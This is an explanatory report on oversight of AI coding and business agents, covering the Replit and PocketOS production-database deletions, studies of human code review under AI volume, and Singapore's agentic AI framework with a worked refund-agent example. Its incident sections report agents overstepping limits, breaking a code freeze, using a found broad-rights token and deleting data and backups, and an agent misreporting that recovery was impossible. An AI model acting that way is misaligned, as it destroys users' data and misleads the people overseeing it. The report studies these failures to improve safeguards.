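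When a user publishes an app, Replit now flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the production database, and applies the changes only after approval. The security company Adversa AI says in *Replit Agent Security Risks* that the agent still has full access to files and the database within the development environment, and that nobody has to approve individual commands. A mistake there does less harm because users can restore the development database together with the code.

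A delay before permanent deletion can also protect data. If a user removes a whole production database, Replit keeps it for seven days so the support team can restore it.

### The agent's report as evidence

According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reversed database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". An ordinary explanation for the false claim about recovery is therefore that the model lacked the information and produced a plausible answer. SaaStr describes the agent as trying to conceal the deletion, but the published messages can't establish that it intended to.

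Checking the agent's claim limited the harm, though it would not have prevented the deletion. Lemkin recovered his data because he tried the rollback against the agent's advice, as the engineer Vanlightly notes. If he had trusted the agent, he might have abandoned data that Replit still held. He told Fortune (2025) that, with what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's report.

Replit has since given the agent access to its documentation. This should make the agent's advice more accurate, but SaaStr still recommends that companies verify recovery procedures without relying on the AI.

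According to Replit's recovery page, users can now restore a production database to any second in the past seven days by default, though they can turn this protection off. A restore replaces the current data, and the user can later restore to an earlier point, but not to a later one. If an agent recommends the wrong moment, following its advice could therefore destroy recent records.

### Deletions at other companies in 2026

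PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a more damaging deletion on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it on X. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

Reports disagree about the agent's task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was doing routine infrastructure work and misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. But the article also prints a message in which the agent says that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, a summary of other outlets' reports, also says the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and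 places it in the staging environment, where developers test software before release.

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One database for development and live use | An access token with broad rights, reportedly from an unrelated file |
| Written rules | A freeze and a file of standing instructions | Cursor's rules and the project's own |
| Backups | Replit's restore function still worked | Reportedly stored on the same volume as the live data |
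| Recovery | Rollback worked by the next day | Reportedly more than 30 hours, using an older backup |

PocketOS had a staging environment, but the same token worked on live data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Separate environments protect live data only if the agent's credentials are separate too, including any it can find in the project's files. A company that checks only the credentials it deliberately gave an agent could easily miss a token like this.

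Crane said that Cursor's rules and his own project's rules had failed at the same time, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Two sets of written rules aren't independent protections if the same model has to follow both. Crane also blamed the infrastructure, because Railway's interface had deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

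Backups made the biggest difference to the outcome. PocketOS lost an estimated three months of data, according to HotHardware, and staff reportedly had to rebuild recent records from payment emails and calendars. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company's customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. A backup in a separate account that the agent's token couldn't reach would have prevented most of this.

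Faster detection would have helped less. Lemkin apparently discovered his loss when he returned for a new session, and the rollback still worked. At PocketOS, even someone watching the screen would have had only nine seconds to react. Noticing the deletion sooner could have shortened the disruption but not saved the backups.

In July 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported a similar case involving a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The agent mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. The report suggests that newer models still make this mistake, though one case can't show whether they make it less often.

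### People delete databases too

Lemkin and Masad agree that the agent deleted the data, but who was responsible is more contested. The Stack leans towards blaming Lemkin, whom it suspects of not having read the documentation. That criticism is fair about the rollback but less fair about the shared database, because Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and Masad said that such a deletion "should never be possible".

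A person with the same access could also have emptied the database by running the wrong command. An agent, though, can go from a mistaken guess to a destructive command in seconds, with no pause in which a colleague might object. The deletion itself is not much faster, since one command typed by a person can delete thousands of files. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, but a script with the same fault could have been just as fast. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another.

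Agents can also take many more actions than people. Suppose one command in 100,000 is disastrous, whether a person or an agent runs it. A programmer who runs 50 commands a day would cause a disaster about once every 2,000 days. An agent that runs 2,000 a day would cause one about every 50 days.

Most people who had deleted a live database would be nervous around databases for years, but a model does not learn lasting lessons from a conversation. A written warning can remind it in later conversations, but Lemkin's agent already had written warnings and broke the freeze again two days after he reported the deletion. On the other hand, a vendor can change its software for every user at once, as Replit did when it separated the databases, while no company can retrain all its programmers that quickly.

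None of this shows that agents delete databases more often than people do, because people's mistakes inside a company rarely make the news.

Coding agents and human programmers need largely the same protections. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that companies should use the controls professional developers already know and never rely on AI guardrails alone. A careful company wouldn't give a new programmer unrestricted access to live data and the only backups on the first day, even with clear instructions not to damage them.

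## Human review of what coding agents produce

On many software teams, a second programmer reads each change before it becomes part of the product. The same check can catch an agent's mistakes, but agents can write changes much faster than people can read them. At one company where programmers doubled their output with AI, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

### A company that set out to double its output

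He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a programmer's proposed set of changes to the shared code. Colleagues can comment on it, and merging makes it part of the product.

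The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with usage logs from the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is about 18%, because 26 is about 18% more than 22. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, because developers start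 at different times. The comparison covered 564 developers, of whom 113 never used the tools.

By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that output at the usage levels of April 2026 was 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods give average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the evidence that output rose is stronger than the evidence about how much.

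He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average because the company was unusually well suited to coding agents. It set no limits on seats or tokens, and spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. It also encouraged experiments, and much of its code was new. After adoption, output rose 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be chance. A company with a fixed budget and twenty-year-old software should expect a smaller gain.

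The upper bound applies only to output, though, and the strain on reviewers could be worse at other companies. A company with the same increase in changes but no automated reviewers would have a harder time reviewing them.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Reviewers also had more to read in each one, as the median length rose from 35 changed lines to 61. This increase is evidence that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target.

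The table converts the shares that He and colleagues report into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. It assumes the earlier shares apply to that period.

| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
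| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests, but nine times as many as before were merged with no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

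AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. This doesn't contradict the overall decline in commenting, because a comparison within one month can't detect a decline that affects every pull request. He and colleagues take the extra comments as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. Reviewers may also have had more questions about code that its nominal author hadn't written.

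Across the company, the 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. Careful review was no faster than before, and the company sped up by letting more changes skip it. Towards the end of the period, it began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

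### Why stable merge and revert rates are weak evidence of quality

The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%, although He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Developers' merge rates did not fall when they adopted AI, so the tools may not be responsible for the decline. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests.

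Merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become easier to get. Reverts are more informative, but they happen only when someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. At April 2026 usage levels, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The records don't show whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, but they also opened more for new features, so there was no sign of unusual repair work.

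He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality and leave open whether problems developed more slowly. Code that works but that nobody on the staff understands would not change any of these figures until someone had to modify it.

### How twice the volume can let through four times the mistakes

Review can get worse while the usual figures barely move. In a hypothetical team, agents and programmers produce 200 changes a day, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. Then the volume doubles, the number of reviewers stays the same, and the catch rate falls to 40%.

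| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong changes | 10 | 20 |
| Caught by reviewers | 7 | 8 |
| Missed | 3 | 12 |

Four times as many mistakes now reach the product, up from three a day to twelve. The reviewers may well feel that review is working, because they catch one more mistake a day than they used to. If they still caught 70% of mistakes, only six a day would get through, so most of the increase comes from weaker review. To keep the number at three, they would have to catch 85% of mistakes with half as much time for each change.

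The revert rate might not reveal any of this. If someone eventually reverts one in ten of the missed mistakes, reverts rise from 0.15% to 0.3% of changes, a difference that would take months to establish at this volume. He and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes reviewers caught, so the fall from 70% to 40% is only an illustration.

An automated reviewer could help. If it caught half of the 20 wrong changes first and people caught 40% of the rest, 6 would get through instead of 12. This assumes that people are no worse at finding the mistakes the AI missed, and that they don't review less carefully because the AI has already checked.

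### From written code to released software

He et al. counted pull requests, which are an earlier stage than a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several later stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

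| What developers produced | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose 180% and releases 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This number expresses how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weights, the output of one stage is

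Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here X is the code from the previous stage, H is the human effort, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by only 21%, while doubling both doubles output. Even an unlimited amount of code, with no added human effort, would raise output by only 26%.

These results are consistent with human bottlenecks, which include deciding what to release and when, as well as review. A team that releases monthly would show no increase in releases even if it doubled the number of improvements in each one. The study covers mostly public projects and excludes the internal software of companies like the one He and colleagues followed.

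Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no rise in the total use of new applications during their first three months. A company that doubles its pull requests therefore has reason to check whether its customers have received anything more.

### How users change their supervision with experience

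Users can supervise an agent while it is running, as well as review its pull requests at the end. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people do this in Claude Code. By default, the program asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to what Anthropic calls full auto-approve, which lets the agent continue without asking.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.

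Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But the higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't prove that they pay closer attention, because users who approve each step can refuse a bad one and so have less need to interrupt. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes users let pass.

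The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that.

The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

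Anthropic examined nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and it could see only part of each customer's system. Anthropic concludes that good oversight doesn't require approving every action. That conclusion suits its business, because it sells the agents, but the other evidence on review also supports it.

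A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Approving every step would be a large part of the job for someone who spends half the working week with an agent.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. tianpan.co's *approval fatigue* (2026), a blog post, compares it to what happens to security analysts who receive thousands of alerts a day, often more than half of them false. If 95 of the last 100 requests were fine, reading the next one carefully seems like a waste of time, so people skim and eventually approve by reflex. Diligence alone doesn't solve this. If one request in 200 is harmful and reading each one properly takes a minute, a reviewer has to read for more than three hours, on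 average, to find one harmful request.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A reviewer can accept even an agent's first change because the code looks tidy and the explanation is confidently worded, so shorter review queues would reduce fatigue but leave much of the bias.

The doubling of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company is weak evidence of approval fatigue. Fatigue would produce such a rise, but a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading the code and finding nothing wrong. Telling the two apart would take an experiment that plants known mistakes in code and counts how many reviewers approve it.

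*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied a related problem, whether people understand code that an agent wrote for them. Users all built the same website, each with one of two randomly assigned assistants based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the code, explained its edits and let the user review them. The other was a chatbot that gave only general syntax help, so users had to write the code themselves. The researchers scored the websites against 15 rules. Users with the agent were more productive but understood less.

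The experiment suggests that a chance to review a change and a written explanation of it aren't enough to make someone understand it, and a person who doesn't understand a change is less able to find mistakes in it. The experiment didn't test whether users accepted faulty edits, so it doesn't measure automation bias. It also used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes, but users might then look even less closely.

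In November 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks warned its clients against "human in the loop theater", which means keeping a person in the loop as an empty approval step rather than a real check. *Human-in-the-loop theater* draws on experience with clients and gives no figures on how common the problem is, but its warning fits the records of He and colleagues' company.

Thoughtworks advises teams to assess their review capacity before they use more agents. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the hypothetical team's 200 changes a day need 50 hours of review, or two hours each from 25 people. At 400 changes a day, the same people working the same hours have seven and a half minutes for each. The team must then find more reviewers, accept fewer changes or decide which ones don't need a full review.

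The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a system encourages approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. A tired reviewer with forty changes waiting will probably take the easier option.

### Four ways to place a person

In a hypothetical shop, an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day with ten tool calls each, and 2% of the refunds are wrong. The times below are rough assumptions, but they show how differently the four forms of review use staff time.

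| Form of review | What it catches | What it misses | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Any visible mistake, before it takes effect | Whatever a tired reviewer no longer reads | 28 hours (10,000 requests, 10 seconds each) |
| Approving consequential actions | Large or irreversible mistakes, before they take effect | Small mistakes, and large ones that look small | 3.3 hours (100 large refunds, 2 minutes each) |
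| Sampling finished work | Frequent mistakes and changes in the error rate | Most individual mistakes | 2.5 hours (50 refunds, 3 minutes each) |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | Runs that go visibly wrong over several minutes | Fast actions and mistakes that look normal | 8 hours (one person for a full shift) |

Having an employee approve every action is less safe than it looks. At most one request in ten would be for a payment, and the rest would be for lookups, messages and other steps that can do little harm. The employee will have approved hundreds of these by the time a wrong refund comes up. A single step can also look right when the whole run is wrong, for example when the agent correctly looks up an order that belongs to a different customer. Reviewing every action suits a new agent with a few cases a day, or a user who is still learning what the agent does.

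Approving only consequential actions saves most of that time, provided the shop classifies them well. On a personal blog, Changkun suggests sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them:

- Reading data needs no approval.
- Reversible changes go into a log.
- Emails and support tickets wait for a person to review them in batches.
- Deletions, money transfers and releases of live software always need approval.

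The same action can belong in different groups. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if an earlier version exists. A list based on command names would have let through the command that Replit's agent ran on Lemkin's database.

For code, the shop might require a person to read every change to payments or customer logins but let an automated reviewer approve a correction to a help page. He and his colleagues recommend deciding this in advance, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. Their company measured success by merged pull requests, which don't show how much reviewing people did or which code went unread.

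Sampling happens too late to stop a payment. A random sample of 50 refunds would contain, on average, one of the day's 20 wrong ones, and on about a third of days it would contain none. But it gives a fair estimate of the error rate, because the reviewer sees ordinary cases and has time to study them. If a model update raised the share of wrong refunds from 2% to 20%, the next day's sample would contain about ten. Sampling is also the only one of the four that covers small refunds at a price the shop could afford indefinitely.

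Monitoring can prevent harm only if the harm happens slowly enough for a person to step in. Someone watching a coding agent can stop it after it has spent ten minutes in the wrong part of a program, with little lost. Nobody could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. A shop can make monitoring more useful by holding refunds for an hour before sending the money, which gives someone time to catch mistakes. Monitoring also requires someone to watch, and Thoughtworks reports that developers increasingly run several agents at once or leave them to work overnight.

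For this shop, approving the large refunds and sampling the rest would take about six hours a day, less than a quarter of the time needed to approve everything. It would still let through most wrong refunds under $100, so the shop must be able to afford them.

Reviewers can also reduce the number of mistakes they have to look for. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) argues that people should build and manage the process in which agents work instead of inspecting every line, a position he calls "on the loop". For example, if reviewers keep finding refunds for items outside the return period in the sample, a date check in the refund tool would stop all of them, so employees wouldn't have to watch for them and correct them one at a time.

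## Setting the limits of a deployment with Singapore's framework

A shop has less to review if its agent can do less. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a detailed guide to choosing an agent's limits. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for the technology and media industries.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, drawing on comments from more than 60 companies.

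The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. A shop that ignored IMDA's advice would still have to answer for an agent that leaked its customers' addresses.

### What a company should do before release

The framework has four parts. IMDA asks companies to:

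- assess the risks and limit them at the planning stage
- make people accountable for the agent, inside the company and at its suppliers
- build in technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards
- tell users what the agent can do, and train employees who work with it

IMDA defines risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its changes. Failures are more likely when the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or more contact with untrusted material, such as web pages and strangers' messages.

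Before release, the company should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, decide which actions require approval, and test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows the rules and handles errors. Some risk always remains, and the company has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written into the agent's instructions. Replit's agent broke the code freeze, which is a good argument for that preference.

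### Stricter advice from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It has much in common with Singapore's framework, including minimal permissions, gradual release and human approval of risky actions. But it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. IMDA sets no such general limit, and one of its case studies is an agent that calculates and pays salaries at the data privacy company Terminal 3.

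A refund agent reads names and addresses and sends money, so under a strict reading of the joint guidance it could only draft refunds. That seems too cautious for small payments at a shop, though it makes sense for critical infrastructure, which the guidance also covers. A low payment limit reduces the task's risk but leaves the customer data just as sensitive.

The joint guidance also covers attackers in more detail. In one scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent and checks the agent's permissions only when the system starts. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the old permissions to access customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the shop's payment service should check every refund separately, and each agent should have its own account.

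The six agencies' suggestion that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes is doubtful. A second agent's approval may not add much protection, as Project Vend's supervising agent showed.

### Does the shop need an agent at all?

Under both guides, a shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a day would first consider solutions simpler than an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do, and the six agencies suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes. If half the requests come from customers who ordered the wrong size, a better size chart might help more than an agent.

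Many of the remaining requests suit a fixed workflow. When the warehouse has scanned a returned item and the money is going back to the original card, ordinary code can approve the refund.

Suppose the shop first sends all 1,000 requests to an agent because customers write in their own words. On a typical day, 400 requests end without a refund because they are only questions, lack information or fall outside the policy. Another 500 qualify for refunds of up to $50, averaging $20, and 100 qualify for larger ones.

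### What the agent may read and do

The agent needs the order, the delivery date, the return status and the refund policy, but not card numbers, other customers' orders or staff email. The customer should log in before the conversation starts, so that the software, not the model, limits the lookup tool to that customer's orders. Otherwise, a stranger who knows someone's name and zip code might persuade the agent to reveal that person's address.

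Withholding data is more reliable than telling an agent to be discreet. In tests that Google ran with Singapore's government, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need. In its reasoning, it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. Terminal 3 avoids this problem by keeping salaries and bank details in a protected system and giving its payroll agent only reference numbers for the employees.

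The refund agent gets four tools, which let it look up the customer's orders, reply in the current conversation, request a refund to the original payment method and pass the case to an employee. It has no tool for changing an address, deleting a record or paying a different card, so a forged letter from head office can't make it do any of these things.

### How a daily cap limits the loss

The agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without a person, but no more than $2,000 in total per day. The payment service keeps the running total S. When the agent requests a refund r, the service pays only if both conditions hold:

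r ≤ $50 and S + r ≤ $2,000

The service adds r to S after each payment and refuses any payment that would take S above $2,000, so the agent can't pay out more than that in a day. This limit holds even if the model misreads an order, accepts a false claim or tries the same refund a thousand times. At worst, the agent makes 40 wrong payments of $50. Terminal 3 similarly declares a maximum for the whole bank transfer before each monthly payroll run.

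The limit works only if the shop closes a few gaps:

- The agent must have no other way to give away money. Store credit, discount codes and free replacements need to count toward the cap or be unavailable.
- If several copies of the agent run at once, they must share one total. The service must also process their requests one at a time, or two copies could both spend the last $50.
- The cap should cover the past 24 hours. If it resets at midnight, a faulty agent could spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.
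- The agent must not be able to change the cap or find a credential that bypasses it, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token with broad rights.

The cap limits the loss per day, but the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices a problem. If every payment is wrong for a week, the shop loses $14,000. The daily refund total wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 500 valid small requests are worth about $10,000 and the agent would reach its cap on an ordinary day too. Someone has to compare the individual refunds with the order and return records.

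### Harms outside the cap

The cap limits only the money lost through mistaken or unauthorised payments. It does not address the other harms among the five kinds that IMDA lists: unfair treatment, leaked data and disruption to other systems.

Wrong refusals are the easiest harm to overlook because they save the shop money. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of the 600 customers who qualify each day, 30 people don't get their money. The agent could still pay out $2,000 to others, so the accounts would look normal. The shop can reduce this harm by letting any customer appeal to an employee. IMDA recommends telling users at the start that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if they disagree with a decision. But some customers won't appeal, so an employee should also check a sample of refusals.

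A data leak can't be undone and may go unnoticed. Restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders keeps a single bad conversation from exposing everyone's orders, but a fault in the tool could still expose them.

The cap also doesn't cover refunds that employees approve. If the agent describes a $900 refund misleadingly and a tired employee approves it, the loss is $900. The approval screen should therefore show the original order and payment records next to the agent's summary.

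### How much autonomy each action gets

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, citing a scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Applied to the shop, they look like this:

| Level | When a person approves | What the refund agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Draft a refund for an employee to issue |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | Look up orders and reply, but ask before each refund |
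| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps, such as payments above a set amount | Issue refunds up to $50 and ask about larger ones |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit the work later | Issue any refund the policy allows |

The $50 rule puts the refund agent at the third level. The shop can still set the level separately for each action, based on how easily someone can undo it, how much harm it can do and how soon anyone would notice.

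| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Largest direct harm | When someone notices | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an order | No, if the data leaks | One customer's data | Perhaps never | Automatic, for the logged-in customer only |
| Refund up to $50 | Seldom | $50 | At the next daily check | Automatic, up to the cap |
| Refund above $50 | Seldom | The price of the order | At the next daily check | An employee approves |
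| Refusing a refund | Yes, if the customer appeals | The refund owed | When the customer complains | Automatic, with a right of appeal |
| Deleting a customer record | Only from a backup | The customer's whole history | Perhaps weeks later | No tool |

The shop can allow small refunds, even though they are hard to recover, because it can afford to lose $50. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, yet its third level lets the agent handle payments below a set amount. Deleting a record may cost the shop less than a large refund, but the deletion can go unnoticed until the customer returns, and the shop doesn't need the agent to delete records.

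Dayos, a company that sells business automation, used similar questions for its own IT support agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

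Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. Suppose 2% of the refunds an agent prepares are wrong and employees catch 70% of those mistakes, so 0.6% of refunds go out wrong. If the shop stops having employees check refunds, the agent's error rate must fall to 0.6% to keep results the same. A good record under supervision is therefore not enough to justify more autonomy, because that record includes the employees' corrections.

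### Escalation, an owner and a way to stop

The agent should hand a case to an employee when:

- the refund is above $50 or would exceed the daily cap
- the customer has already had a refund in the past 30 days
- the customer wants the money sent somewhere other than the original payment method
- the customer disputes a refusal or asks for a person
- the message mentions an injury or legal action
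- a tool fails twice in a row

Ordinary code can enforce most of these rules. Only the ones about what a message means depend on the model. A button that connects the customer to an employee would make the fourth rule more reliable. The six agencies add that an agent should, by default, stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, but an agent may not recognise its own uncertainty. IMDA suggests including a confidence score with approval requests. In the Princeton study, however, most models' confidence did little to separate successful runs from failed ones, so the shop shouldn't use that score to decide which cases reach a person.

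The shop also needs a named owner for the agent, such as the head of customer service. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, the "use case owner" of a report-writing agent remains accountable for its use and has to confirm that it serves a real business need. In the shop, the agent's owner would receive the alerts, read the results of the daily check and decide when to change the limits. The owner should need the finance department's agreement to raise the cap. A new model should also trigger a fresh review.

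Employees must be able to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions. An employee should be able to press a button that disables the agent's account at the payment service and sends new requests to staff. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. The shift supervisor should be able to use the button without waiting for the owner, since an unnecessary stop causes only some delay. If no employee is available to approve a large refund, the refund should wait. IMDA recommends this default whenever the approval process fails.

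### What tight limits cost

Tight limits take away much of an agent's benefit. With a $2,000 cap and an average refund of $20, the agent can issue only 100 of the 500 small refunds. Employees have to approve the other 400 and the 100 large ones.

The agent still saves a lot of work, because it reads the messages, finds the orders and prepares the refunds. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to handle a request from the beginning and two minutes to approve one the agent has prepared. Without the agent, the day's 1,000 requests take about 83 hours of work. With it, 500 approvals take about 17 hours, and 50 appeals at five minutes each take about four more hours.

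The shop can also raise the cap as it gathers evidence. A $10,000 cap would cover all the small refunds and save another 13 hours a day, worth about $330 at $25 an hour. With no one checking these refunds first, about $110 more in wrong refunds would go out each day, assuming the same 2% error rate and 70% catch rate. That leaves a gain of about $220 a day. But on a day when everything goes wrong, the shop would lose up to $8,000 more than before, which would cancel the gain from 36 normal days. The higher cap is worthwhile only if such days are rarer than that. The shop can't know this on the first day, so it has good reason to start with a low cap.

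### Too many cases for the staff

Even 21 hours of escalations a day could overwhelm a small team, and employees who fall behind may start approving refunds without reading them. Sending simple cases to a fixed workflow would help more than asking people to work faster. If code can confirm 300 of the 400 remaining small refunds from the warehouse scan and the original payment record, the daily work falls to about 11 hours. These refunds don't need to count toward the agent's cap, because the code independently checks that the shop owes the money.

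GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took a similar approach with its coding agents. It let programmers run the agents in isolated environments where some commands no longer needed approval, so people had fewer requests to read.

To detect careless approval, IMDA suggests tracking how often employees reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Both figures are hard to interpret. If 2% of refunds are wrong, even a perfect reviewer rejects only one in 50, so a low rejection rate may mean that the agent is usually right. A sudden change is more informative, such as a drop in average approval time from two minutes to ten seconds.

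The shop should also set a maximum queue length. Once the queue is full, the agent can tell customers how long they will wait, and the owner can bring in more staff. Raising the $50 limit to clear the queue would loosen the control just when employees have the least time to notice mistakes.

### Can voluntary guidance work?

IMDA does not require anyone to prove that a refund agent has a cap. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reports that in October 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, encouraged private companies to take appropriate care with agents but announced no new duty. The government is reviewing its rules, and The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that Teo named tighter regulatory oversight as one possible safeguard where the potential harm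 is greater.

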